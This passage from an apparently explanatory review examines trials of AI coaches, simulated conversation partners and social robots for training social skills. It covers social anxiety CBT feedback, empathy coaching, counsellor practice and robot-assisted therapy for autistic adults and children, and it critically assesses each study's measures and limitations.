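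About 30 per cent of the participants had a diagnosis of autism or ADHD. Among coached participants, those with such a diagnosis finished with more social anxiety than the others, after allowing for their starting scores. The analysis included only 38 people and didn't separate the two conditions, but it suggests that a coach designed for socially anxious people in general may not suit autistic users.

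Messages were encrypted on participants' phones, which protected their privacy but prevented the researchers from seeing how often people used the coach. The published results also don't include the number of people who did the exposure exercises. The coach may have led participants to have more conversations with other people, or it may only have given them something to talk to.

### The Stockholm trial

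The largest trial tested AI in a narrower role, commenting on homework. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 Swedish adults to six groups, five of which took the same nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The course's nine modules included one on behavioural experiments and two on gradually facing feared situations, according to the trial's registration, *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (ISRCTN, 2026).

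Participants in four of these groups sent in their homework and received written feedback about once a week. In two groups the feedback came from an AI, and in the other two from one of 13 therapists, most of them psychology students in their last term of clinical training. Within each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source and misled the other. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth waited. Participants had agreed in advance that they might be misled about some aspects of the treatment.

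The AI drafted its comments from the course manual and the participant's weekly anxiety scores, earlier homework and messages. A licensed psychologist read every draft before it was sent and made no changes.

The table compares scores on the Social Phobia Inventory after nine weeks. A positive difference means the first group was more anxious. The 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

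| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback vs human feedback | 1.15 | −3.62 to 5.91 |
| Told "AI" vs told "human" | −0.73 | −5.52 to 4.06 |
| Any feedback vs no feedback | 0.96 | −4.69 to 6.60 |
| Any treatment vs waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 |

The course clearly helped. People who took it ended up almost 14 points less anxious than those on the waiting list, a large effect (d = 1.23). The size of the effect is less certain, because only 116 of the 220 people in treatment completed the final questionnaire, compared with 37 of the 43 on the waiting list. If people who weren't improving were more likely to stop answering, the true benefit is smaller.

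The comparison between AI and human feedback was inconclusive. The researchers had decided to call AI feedback no worse than human feedback if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, but the interval extends to 5.91. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, average scores were 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback. The main analysis gives a smaller gap because it also uses the weekly scores of people who later stopped answering. A further analysis put the probability that AI feedback was meaningfully worse at about 17 per cent, and the probability that it was meaningfully better at about 4 per cent.

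The researchers planned for 480 participants but stopped early, and a larger trial would have narrowed these ranges. They registered the trial in April 2026, when recruitment was nearly over. All the outcomes were self-reported. Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback.

### When feedback makes no visible difference

Participants who received no feedback did about as well as those who received it from AI or a therapist, so the trial found no sign that feedback from either source helped. If neither source added much, AI and human feedback would produce similar results even if one was considerably better written. Hlynsson and colleagues therefore warn against reading the comparison between AI and therapists as evidence that either kind of feedback works.

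It doesn't show that feedback is useless either, because only 20 of the 44 people in the no-feedback group completed the final questionnaire, and the interval is consistent with a moderate benefit. But a course can help considerably without a therapist. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* reports two trials of a web-only programme. In one, users' scores on the same questionnaire fell by 12.9 points, compared with 7.5 in the control group.

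The false labels had no detectable effect on anxiety, although 74 per cent of people asked beforehand had rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback. But many participants didn't believe the labels. At the end, participants rated the source of their feedback from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those told it was human gave an average of only 46.5, and those told it was AI gave 26.5. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how people would react if they were sure. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that some of those who received AI feedback wrote back that their therapist had chosen the right profession, so they were evidently convinced that the feedback was human.

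A psychologist reviewed the AI's drafts to catch the rare dangerous reply. No draft needed changing, so participants read exactly what the AI had written, which is encouraging about its ordinary quality. But 88 people over nine weeks are too few to show how often a dangerous reply would occur. Carlbring told Stockholm University, "We have not shown that AI can replace psychologists". The team plans a larger study to test whether AI feedback is fully equivalent to a therapist's.

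### Practice that already involves people

The AI in the Stockholm trial was a coach that gave written feedback about once a week on the same exercises that the other treatment groups had. No one practised with an AI playing a colleague or a stranger, so the results are not evidence for simulated conversation. Even if a larger trial showed that AI feedback works as well as a therapist's, practising with VChatter's characters could still be poor preparation for talking to people in a real café.

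The Stockholm approach avoids one part of the transfer problem because users practise with, and learn about, the people they fear instead of a rehearsal agent. For example, someone who expects her colleagues to go quiet if she joins them at lunch does so as homework and writes down what happens. The coach can then ask what she had predicted, whether she used any safety behaviours, and what she could try next.

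What she learns may not carry over to her neighbours, and she may stop joining in once the course ends. The coach also relies on her account, so if she stared at her plate throughout lunch and doesn't mention it, the coach won't give feedback on it. The exercise only works if she does it, so a gentle simulated lunch might be a useful first step for someone too frightened to approach the table.

Researchers could test whether practising with an agent is a useful first step by giving everyone the same real-life exercises, letting a randomly chosen half rehearse each one with an agent first, and counting how many exercises each half went on to do. The Stockholm trial recorded logins, worksheets and messages, but its main results don't include the number of real encounters. Its follow-up questionnaires, due by February 2027, should show whether people still feel less anxious six months after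 treatment, but not whether they talk to more people.

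## Practice with and without feedback in the Lend an Ear experiment

In the Stockholm trial, feedback made no detectable difference to people whose exercises already involved other people, but it seems to matter much more when the partner is simulated. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort a troubled chatbot character in each of three short conversations. Participants who read an AI coach's comments between conversations improved considerably, at least by the researchers' measure, while those who only practised did not improve.

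The Lend an Ear experiment examines whether users learn from the practice or from the feedback on it, a question that Noora's trial left open.

### Three conversations, four groups

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and roughly matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant exchanged text messages with three of five characters played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One character had lost a job, one had missed a promotion, one felt undervalued at work, one had a mother with cancer and one had just lost his father. In each conversation, the character wrote first, and the participant then had four minutes to offer support.

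The researchers gave every character a history. Emily, a 52-year-old human resources manager, has just lost her job by email after weeks of rumours. Her friends tell her she'll find something in no time, but according to her script, she needs someone to accept that she is scared. The other four scripts end in much the same way, so all the characters want sympathy more than practical help, which isn't true of everyone who has just lost a job.

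Between conversations, the four groups did different things:

- The practice-alone group went straight on to the next character.
- The video group watched two clips, 57 and 35 seconds long, in which a communication expert explained why cheering people up is the wrong goal and what to say instead.
- The coach group read about 120 words of comments from GPT-4o on the conversation they had just finished, and could ask it questions.
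- The last group got both the videos and the coach.

The coach worked from sample conversations with example feedback. In one sample, the user hears that someone missed a promotion and suggests talking to the boss. The feedback praises the user's initial sympathy, explains that unrequested advice can imply the adviser knows better, and recommends asking how the person feels. In the experiment, about a third of the coach's sentences encouraged people to validate emotions, and about a quarter discouraged giving advice.

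### Six behaviours and the overall score

GPT-4o also scored the conversations, rating each from 1 to 5 on six behaviours. Three raised the participant's overall score: encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions, and demonstrating understanding, for instance by paraphrasing. The other three lowered it: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing the other person's emotions. The overall score is the sum of the first three ratings minus the sum of the other three, and ranges from −12 to 12.

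The researchers measured improvement by comparing each person's first conversation with the average of the second and third. As in the Amsterdam trial, they counted a change as reliable only if it was larger than measurement error could explain.

| Between conversations | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Average gain over practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 standard deviations |
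| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 standard deviations |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 standard deviations |

By this test, about 2.5 per cent of people would seem to improve even if nobody had learned anything, so the 2.9 per cent in the practice-alone group is close to no effect. That group's averages on the six behaviours barely changed either. However, its members had only three four-minute conversations, so the result doesn't show what weeks of practice would do.

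With the coach, 50 of 231 people improved reliably. Some of the others probably improved too, but by less than the test could detect. The coach group's overall score rose by almost 3 points on average. Kumar and colleagues treat 2.9 points as one standard deviation, although scores in the first conversation had a standard deviation of 4.1. Dividing by 4.1, which is closer to how d is usually calculated, gives gains of about 0.4 standard deviations for the videos, 0.7 for the coach and 0.9 for both. These are still sizeable effects for a few minutes of instruction.

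The coach's comments, like Noora's exercises, revealed what the test measured. The videos gave a similar hint, but the coach produced a larger gain, so comments on a person's own conversation seem to add something. Still, the videos produced more than half the coach's gain with a minute and a half of general advice.

The videos also reduced unsolicited advice as much as the coach did. A rule against giving advice is easy to follow as soon as you hear it. The coach's biggest advantage was in encouraging the other person to say more, where its effect was about three times that of the videos. Perhaps this is harder to learn from a general rule, because a good question depends on what the other person has just told you.

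### One participant before and after coaching

Kumar and colleagues reproduce two conversations from one of the participants who improved most. In the first, a character named Rachel says that her mother has cancer. The participant replies that their own mother had the same diagnosis last year. Rachel, who needed comfort herself, then offers sympathy and asks how they coped. The participant tells her to take one day at a time. When she worries about leaving her job to be with her mother, they tell her to take leave and add that they once went home for a month.

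By the third conversation, the participant has had two rounds of coaching. Dan, another character, says that his father died last week. The participant says sorry, offers to be there for him and asks what he most wanted his father to know. After Dan answers, the participant asks about his fondest memory, and Dan describes summer fishing trips with his father. The participant says how good the relationship sounds. They slip back a little only at the end, when they tell Dan that his father wouldn't want him to be sad.

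A death may prompt condolences more readily than a diagnosis does, so the change of subject could explain some of the difference. The scoring also counts mentioning a similar experience as a fault if it draws attention to the speaker, as Noora did with "Me too", though some people in Rachel's position might be glad to hear from someone who has been through it.

### Copied phrases and human readers

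Coached participants could have raised their scores by repeating the coach's sentences, but few did. Of the coach group's later conversations, 1.3 per cent contained a complete phrase that the coach had recommended. About a quarter contained three consecutive words from one of the coach's examples, but these were often common phrases such as "tell me more".

The researchers also measured how similar participants' messages were to one another. The coach group's messages remained about as varied as those of people who only practised, and the messages of the group with both videos and the coach became slightly more alike by the third conversation. When four language models played the supporter, their messages were far more alike than those of any human group.

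People who don't copy exact wording can still learn a formula, such as always naming the feeling and then asking an open question. A friend who heard the same formula every week might tire of it. The experiment didn't test this, because no participant talked to the same character twice.

GPT-4o played the characters, coached the participants and scored their conversations, giving higher scores for the same six behaviours it coached. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. They chose the higher-scoring conversation 51 per cent of the time when the scores were one point apart, 73 per cent when they were five points apart and 93 per cent when they were ten points apart.

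The scores reflect something ordinary readers recognise, but small differences mean little. Kumar and colleagues estimate that readers would prefer a conversation that scored three points higher, the coach's average gain, about two thirds of the time. But their statistical model predicts 65 per cent only at a difference of five points, so around 60 per cent seems more likely. The readers were also judging how someone else would feel, since nobody in the experiment was being comforted about a real problem.

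### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Before the first conversation, participants filled in questionnaires on how empathetic they were. One question asked whether they felt pain in their own leg when a film character hurt theirs. The answers explained less than 0.5% of the variation in how well people expressed empathy. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't convey it.

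The questionnaires measured a general tendency to share other people's feelings, which may differ from what participants felt for Rachel or Dan. Some people may feel little for a fictional character and still write a supportive reply. But the result is a good reason not to assume that someone who says little to an upset colleague doesn't care.

Participants were also poor judges of their own performance. After the conversations, 87 per cent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o rated only 9 per cent as doing so effectively. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74 and 18 per cent. Participants who gave themselves high ratings scored hardly any better than those who gave themselves low ones. Strict scoring by GPT-4o could explain the gaps in the percentages, but it wouldn't explain why self-ratings were so weakly related to scores.

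### Counsellors who practised without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, also compared practice alone with practice plus feedback. They recruited 94 novices who were interested in counselling and had less than a year's experience. The experiment used CARE, a system that combines simulated patients with an AI coach. An earlier tool of the same name only suggested replies. Each participant had a ten-minute text conversation with one simulated patient, practised for twenty minutes with a second, and then had a ten-minute test conversation with a third.

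One randomly chosen group could read a coach's feedback on each message they wrote while practising. The coach pointed out strengths and weaknesses, explained what the counsellor should be aiming for at that moment, and suggested another way to word the message. The other group practised without feedback. Software then identified strong uses of three listening skills, as well as suggestions that needed improvement. One of the three skills is reflection, which means saying back to the patient something they have just expressed.

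The table shows how the share of messages containing each behaviour changed from the first conversation to the last, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Behaviour | Practice alone | Practice and feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 | 15.0* |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7* | 2.3 |
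| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6* | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9* | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Empathy was the only behaviour that differed reliably between the feedback and practice-alone groups (d = 0.72), and almost two thirds of that difference came from a decline in the practice-alone group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback prevented a decline in empathy than that it increased empathy. Reflections and questions improved in the feedback group, but not reliably more than in the practice-alone group.

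The patients' behaviour may explain the decline. They were instructed to resist suggestions, so counsellors learned to make fewer poor ones with or without a coach. But the patients did not respond differently to empathy, so counsellors had no reason to keep offering it. The third patient was also less open about feelings, which may have led counsellors to ask for facts instead. That could account for some of the decline but not for the difference between the two groups, since both met the same patient.

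Feedback may have mattered less in the Stockholm trial because colleagues at lunch react to what someone does, and people can learn from those reactions even without a coach's comments. People can learn from a simulated partner only through the reactions its designers have built in. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and the Stockholm result was uncertain.

The CARE coach also had faults. One participant, who got suggestions for improvement on six of seven replies, felt that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Another, who had experience with substance use, thought the coach's feedback focused so much on empathy that it missed a possible danger to the patient's children. Others noticed contradictions between successive comments. Louie and colleagues suggest showing one example of each kind of mistake instead of correcting every message.

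### Whether the gains last without the coach

*Development and Evaluation of ClientBot* (Tanana, Soma and colleagues, 2019) reports an older experiment that tested what happens when the feedback stops. 151 people without counselling training practised with a simulated client. All read an introduction to reflections and open questions, but only one group got feedback while practising. In the last five minutes, when neither group got feedback, that group used 76 per cent more reflections than the other. It had also asked more open questions while it was getting feedback, but not after the feedback stopped.

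*IMBUE* (2024) describes a system for practising difficult conversations using skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that includes training in how to deal with other people. In its trial with 86 participants, simulated practice alone increased confidence and reduced negative emotions. Adding feedback during the conversation increased both benefits and improved skill. The improvement in skill carried over to other situations, but people became calmer and more confident only about the situation they had rehearsed. Someone who dreads a particular talk with their landlord may therefore need to rehearse that talk, even if practising with other characters teaches the same skills.

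### Confidence as a measure of skill

In the CARE experiment, people who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening skills (d = 0.44), although their reflections and questions had not reliably improved and their empathy had declined. On average, they ranked themselves about 12 percentile points below their measured performance at the start and about 6 points above it by the end. Developers often ask users whether they feel more confident, because a questionnaire is cheaper than a conversation test, but these results show that the answer can be misleading.

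How much people like an exercise is also a poor guide to how well it works. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, tested a spoken version of CARE for five weeks with 25 psychotherapy students. After each practice session, the software chose one of four review activities at random. The students' favourite combined AI feedback with line-by-line reflection, in which they compared their reply with the AI's and then wrote a new one. They rated its usefulness at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback.

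Yet in the session after this favourite activity, students asked fewer strong questions. The drop may not be real, because it was only just significant and a software fault had affected about half of the sessions in the comparison condition. Louie and colleagues also suggest that students were trying out techniques the software didn't measure. Either way, nobody could have predicted the drop from the students' ratings. The form of the feedback affected those ratings, since students found AI feedback no more useful than none when they reflected only on the session as a whole.

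da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, reviewed 73 sources on AI in the training of therapists. They warn against treating a trainee's confidence, performance on a simulated task and effect on clients as interchangeable.

### Who practised, and with whom

Kumar and colleagues did not select participants for autism or social anxiety and don't report results for either group, so the experiment doesn't show how these groups would respond to the coach's feedback. An anxious person might take the comments as proof that they had failed, as the discouraged counsellor did with CARE. An autistic person might find explicit comments more useful than the average participant did, or might object to the idea of good conversation they are based on.

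Lend an Ear reaches level 2 of the transfer ladder because its later conversations were with new characters but still with a language model. Participants took more than a minute, on average, to reply, while a friend talking in person expects an answer within seconds. Each character mentioned a problem in the opening message, so participants didn't have to notice that someone who seemed fine was upset. The experiment took about twenty minutes, and the researchers did not test anyone again later.

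The CARE experiment has the same limit, since its final patient was also simulated. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, found both similarities and differences in how novice counsellors communicated with human role-players and with simulated clients. A good score with a model is therefore some evidence of how someone would do with a person, but it doesn't replace testing them with one.

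### Rehearsal and a human opponent

An earlier experiment on conflict did end with a conversation with a human. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a system around a theory that classifies what people do in a dispute. They can discuss what each side needs (interests), appeal to rules or fairness (rights), or make threats (power). Threats tend to provoke more threats, so under the theory it is better to discuss interests and make concrete proposals.

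In Rehearsal, GPT-4 plays the opponent in a text argument, and the user gets feedback on strategy. The software first selects the opponent's next strategy and estimates how close the two sides are to a resolution, then writes a matching reply. This keeps the opponent from giving in too soon, as the model otherwise tended to do.

All 40 participants watched a four-minute video about the strategies and had a written summary of them. Half then practised up to three simulated conflicts, with a limit of 25 minutes for the training. The other half went straight to the tests. In the main test, each participant argued with a researcher by text for ten turns, about a conflict the participant had not seen before. Participants knew they were writing to a real person, and the researcher did not know who had practised.

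Those who had practised referred to interests an average of 3.0 times per conversation, compared with 1.5 in the other group, and made 2.9 proposals, compared with 1.5. They made fewer threats or similar power moves, 1.0 compared with 2.9. They also scored higher on a quiz about the strategies, 13.8 against 11.3 out of 20. That difference was not reliable, though a larger study might have confirmed it.

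This is level 3 evidence from a human conversation, but the researcher playing the opponent followed rules. The researcher began with a hostile move, retaliated against hostile replies and gave way after repeated cooperation, much as the simulated opponent did. These rules also magnified differences between participants, because a calm reply made the next one easier and a threat made another more likely. Real arguments can calm down or escalate in the same way, but a real opponent may stay angry however well someone behaves.

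Rehearsal also can't show whether the practice or the feedback helped, because no group practised without feedback. The test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

Self-ratings again reflected behaviour poorly, this time erring in the opposite direction. After the final argument, people who had practised rated themselves as more forceful and less yielding than the other group, although they had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that training had made them better at recognising their own forceful moves.

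Two of the people who had practised mentioned interests only once in the final argument, even though both had done fairly well on the quiz. One of them said that the training had taught them new methods, but that the other person in the argument had been rude from the start and "I did not want them to get their way".

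## Robots and virtual characters that train speech, gaze and timing

The participants in Lend an Ear and Rehearsal typed their side of the conversation, so they could delete a clumsy sentence before anyone saw it, which people can't do when they speak. They also got no practice in starting to speak before a pause becomes awkward, stopping when the other person wants a turn, or using their voice, face and eyes.

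A camera and a microphone can pick up much of how a person speaks and moves, and software can turn the recording into measurements of pitch, posture or gaze direction. An agent could use these to react at once, as a conversation partner would, for example by looking puzzled when the user mumbles, or to comment afterwards, as a coach would. The two systems for adults described below, an animated trainer and a home robot, do surprisingly little of this immediate reacting.

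### How Rei scores a voice and a face

Tanaka's animated trainer, Rei, plays the other person in role-plays and also gives feedback. Each skill has seven versions of the role-play, set in places such as a school or a workplace. Rei speaks first when the learner is practising listening or refusing a request, and the learner speaks first when practising making a request or expressing positive feelings. The feedback afterwards includes clips from the recording. Each weekly visit covered three skills in at most half an hour.

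Rei chooses replies by searching the learner's speech for keywords such as "I understand". If it finds none, a language model picks the keyword closest in meaning. The replies therefore depend only on words, so a learner who says the same thing gets the same reply whether staring at the floor or smiling at the screen. A statistical model that imitates psychiatrists' ratings later scores gaze, posture and voice.

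The trained group improved more than the untrained group on measures of self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with difficulties (r = 0.53), and of how anxious people felt at that moment (r = 0.49). By convention, an r of 0.5 is large. But at least half of each difference came from the untrained group getting worse. Its self-efficacy fell by 0.44 points while the trained group's rose by 0.44, and its anxiety rose by 2.2 points while the trained group's fell by 1.9. The total scores on the same two questionnaires did not differ reliably, and scores on the Liebowitz social anxiety scale went up slightly in both groups.

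The evidence for the improvement that blinded raters saw in clarity of speech (r = 0.30) is also weaker than it looks. Each of the 18 participants did three role-plays, and the published figures fit a calculation that treated all 54 as independent. One person's performances tend to resemble each other, so such a calculation overstates the evidence. The trial did not recruit autistic people, so it can't show how they would respond to Rei.

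### Small talk with Jibo

*A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025) describes a system that autistic adults can use at home. Its tabletop robot, Jibo, is about 28 centimetres tall and can turn to face any direction. A camera and microphone sit on a mast above its head.

The user picks a daily training window of up to three hours, during which Jibo starts several short conversations at irregular intervals. Before each one, software checks whether the user has company by counting the people in view and working out whether any voices come from people in the room or from the television. If two or more people seem to be talking to each other, Jibo skips the conversation.

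At first Jibo looks up and says, "The training window has started. Remember to make eye contact and greet me." Over the following sessions the reminder gets shorter, and Jibo waits longer for the user to speak first. GPT-3.5 then writes Jibo's side of a chat that lasts 8 to 12 rounds. Language models tend to be too wordy and too helpful for small talk, so a second copy of the model checks each reply before Jibo says it. The checker rejected 65 per cent of first drafts, mostly because they were too long.

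When the chat ends, Jibo switches from partner to coach. Its light ring turns blue and its voice becomes more formal. It might praise the user for asking about its hobbies and ask them to talk about their own next time. If someone keeps breaking the same rule, Jibo acts out a dialogue that follows it, turning from side to side to play both speakers.

This feedback covers what people say, not how they say it. The checker assesses brevity, tone (how positive the words are), coherence and whether users give too much specific detail. Ramnauth and colleagues give no example of Jibo commenting on a user's gaze or pauses after a conversation, and they don't describe any reaction to a user who looks away.

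### What changed in a week

Twenty-five autistic adults aged 18 to 68, ten of whom lived with caregivers, had the robot Jibo at home for about a week and completed nine sessions on average. Research assistants reviewed the recordings and marked by hand whether the user made eye contact with Jibo during each turn. Users made eye contact in 24 per cent of turns in the first session and 51 per cent in the last. The proportion of conversations that users started rose from 34 to 64 per cent.

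That second figure would probably have gone up even if nobody had learned anything, because Jibo gave users more and more time to go first. This doesn't explain the increase in eye contact, but people may look at a robot more once they are used to it. The study had no comparison group, and Ramnauth and colleagues accept that familiarity or novelty could account for both changes.

Users' turns also grew longer, from 4.4 to 5.3 seconds, which the researchers interpret as more balanced conversation. But Jibo told users to be more concise in 27 per cent of sessions, and anyone who followed that advice would have appeared to improve less on this measure.

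All these measurements come from conversations with Jibo, so they are at level 1 of the transfer ladder. The only evidence about conversations with other people comes from interviews. One participant reported using Jibo's tips on follow-up questions with coworkers, and one parent said their daughter now joined in at the dinner table. These reports are encouraging, but everyone interviewed knew what the robot was for, and there were no recordings of family dinners from before it arrived to compare with the parent's account.

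The speech recognition also caused problems. It had been trained mainly on non-autistic speakers and sometimes misheard or missed people with unusual pauses or intonation, which made the system poorly suited to teaching them timing. Jibo occasionally turned towards a face on television or a reflection in a mirror. When one man mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, Jibo started asking about cheeses.

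### A month with a robot, tested without it

In an earlier Yale study, *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) placed an early version of the robot Jibo in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12, and tested the children with a person while the robot was absent. The child, a caregiver and the robot were to spend half an hour a day for a month on stories and touch-screen games. In one game, the child built a rocket while the caregiver looked away, then had to describe it well enough for the caregiver to build an identical one.

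The robot also demonstrated how to use gaze. It looked at the child, then at the screen, then at the caregiver, to encourage the child to follow its gaze. This targets joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. To test joint attention, a researcher gave the child six prompts during play, checking, for instance, whether the child followed the researcher's gaze or responded to their own name. Nine children had usable scores from all four tests.

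| Time of test | Average joint attention score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot sessions began | 16.89 |
| First day with the robot | 15.67 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.89 |
| 30 days after the robot sessions ended | 18.22 |

Scores didn't rise in the month before the robot sessions, which makes it less likely that the later gain came from growing older or repeating the test. They then rose by 5.2 points, a reliable improvement. Thirty days after the sessions ended, about half of that gain remained, and those 2.6 points could have been due to chance (P = 0.083). The children scored only 1.3 points higher than on their first test. Nine children are too few to show whether any of the benefit lasted.

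This is level 3 evidence, a staged encounter with a person, and few robot studies had reached that level. But the robot may not have caused the improvement. The children also had a daily half-hour of structured play with a parent or grandparent, and no group played the same games without a robot. Scassellati and colleagues say that their study can't measure the robot's contribution separately.

Caregivers' ratings of the children's eye contact with other people rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5. The caregivers had joined in every session. On the first day, they all rated the child's eye contact with them at exactly 3, which looks more like a neutral starting mark than an observation.

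### Adding a robot to human teaching

To find out what a robot adds, researchers need a group that gets the same lessons without one. Chung, Sin and Chow (2025), in *Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation of children*, randomly divided 60 autistic children equally among a robot programme, a programme with a human instructor, and no programme. Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, explains that the two taught groups had the same content over 12 weekly sessions. The robot, a humanoid called NAO about the size of a two-year-old, assisted a therapist.

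In an observational assessment of the children, the robot group improved more in communication and reciprocal interaction than either of the other groups. On the parents' questionnaire, both taught groups did better than the untaught group, but Hedrih reports no reliable difference between the two taught groups. The trial's registration, Education University of Hong Kong's *Robotic Intervention Framework for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, lists the parents' questionnaire as the primary outcome.

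The observed result is still interesting because it concerns behaviour with a person. However, the Education University of Hong Kong registered the trial as open-label, with no blinding, so the assessors may have known which children had worked with the robot. Chung and colleagues did not follow the children up and recommend that later trials do so.

Some earlier evidence suggests that such gains can last after the robot is gone. Chung (2021), in *Robot-mediated social skill intervention programme for children with autism spectrum disorder*, studied 15 children who first had lessons with a human instructor alone, then with the robot NAO as an assistant, then without it again. The children made more eye contact with the instructor and spoke first more often once NAO had joined, and they kept this up after it was removed. But the instructor was part of the training from the beginning, so a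 new teacher or a classmate would have been a harder test of whether the gains carry over.

Two newer trials found that robot-assisted therapy and conventional therapy had equivalent outcomes for autistic children, according to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism*. The first included 69 children with an average age of 4.4, and the second 63 with an average age of 5.9. Scimex's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* attributes both trials to Daniel David and colleagues. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that children in the first trial were more engaged with the robot, as measured by smiling and eye contact. Neither trial had an untreated group, so the equivalent outcomes don't prove that either therapy worked.

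### Whether a body helps skills carry over

A physical robot may teach gaze better than a character on a screen. Like a portrait, a face on a flat screen seems to look at you wherever you stand. It can't clearly look at the cup on your left, but a robot can turn towards it. Scassellati and colleagues also cite research in which autistic children behaved more socially towards an adult when the third party was a robot than when it was a tablet game or another adult. Here the robot helps by giving the child and the adult something to share.

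Attention to the robot is a less promising sign of transfer. *Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children* (2026) reports that four autistic children made more frequent and longer eye contact with a robot than with a human instructor. The robot might therefore be a good place to start, but the result also shows that looking at a robot and looking at a person are different tasks. Engagement alone isn't enough, since the more engaged children in David's first trial didn't learn more.

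Robots don't always keep children's interest. In Scassellati's study they largely did, with sessions lasting 25 minutes at the end of the month compared with 27 at the beginning. But *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* (Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues, 2025), a review of eight studies, describes one in which children's joint attention improved while their attention to the robot gradually declined. This is arguably a good result, because the training is meant to help children notice more of what other people notice, even if they lose interest in the robot.

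The kind of body may also matter. In a trial with 45 children that Tsapanou and colleagues review, training with a humanoid robot improved understanding of other people's thoughts, but training with a small toy robot did not. In another trial, children who worked with a live dog improved more in emotional attunement than those with a robot dog. Some children may do badly with any robot. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes a trial with toddlers in which some improved and others got worse.

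*Building and testing of a robotic intervention framework* (Chung, Sin and Chow, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of seven randomised trials in which robot programmes had a pooled effect on social functioning of 0.35, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.61 for the true average. This suggests that the programmes help somewhat, but it doesn't show how much the robot's physical body contributes. To find out, researchers would have to give the same lessons with a robot, with the same character on a screen, and with a person alone, then test everyone with a stranger in a room with no robot. None of the trials described here did this.

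### Eye contact as a goal

Robotics researchers use eye contact both as a sign that people enjoy a session and as a skill the session teaches. David's team counted it as engagement. Ramnauth and colleagues treated a rise in eye contact as evidence both that the system performed well and that the user had improved. But people may look at the robot Jibo more because it is fun, without necessarily getting better at talking to other people.

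It's also unclear how much eye contact would be enough. Non-autistic people look away too, especially while they think. Ramnauth and colleagues don't report how often non-autistic users look at Jibo, so readers can't tell whether 51 per cent of turns is too low, about right or more than most people would manage.

Autistic adults did not ask for this training in the survey that preceded it. Ramnauth and colleagues asked 50 of them which conversational skills they wanted to improve. The most common answer was keeping a conversation balanced (78 per cent), followed by managing anxiety (70 per cent), starting conversations (54 per cent), discussing general topics (40 per cent) and changing topic smoothly (36 per cent). Eye contact was not among these five themes, though some respondents may not have thought of it as a conversational skill. One who mentioned it described "a debilitating consciousness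 about my eye contact and posture". A robot that opens with a reminder to make eye contact could make this self-consciousness worse.

Joint attention is easier to justify as a goal than eye contact because it gives the child information. A child who notices what a parent is looking at may see a dog coming, and can often do so by following a turned head or a pointing finger, without eye contact. Eye contact for its own sake mostly affects how a person comes across. An adult may want to practise it before a job interview, but making it the default goal risks training people in masking, which means hiding autistic behaviour to pass as non-autistic.

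### The STEPS trial

A large Danish trial, STEPS, may show whether training of this kind increases masking. *The Effect of Virtual Reality–Based Social Cognitive Training for Autistic Adults* (Andresen, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan to randomly assign 140 autistic adults to virtual reality training plus their usual support, or to usual support alone. In 12 weekly one-hour sessions, a therapist runs role-plays in settings such as a bus, a café or an office, choosing from 100 virtual characters to suit the participant's goals.

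The software can replay a role-play from the point of view of the other person in the scene, such as a stranger on a bus. This gives the participant feedback on posture and timing without a score. If the participant agrees, a relative joins one session at the start and one at the end to help the participant use the skills in daily life.

The main outcome is the participants' own answers to a 65-item questionnaire on social difficulties. Participants will know whether they had the training, and the comparison group gets no matching activity. Assessors who don't know who had the training will also score performance tasks, including one on conversational skills. People who know the participants will fill in their own version of the questionnaire. The last assessment comes three months after the training ends. By December 2025 the team had enrolled 97 people, and it expected results in December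 2026.

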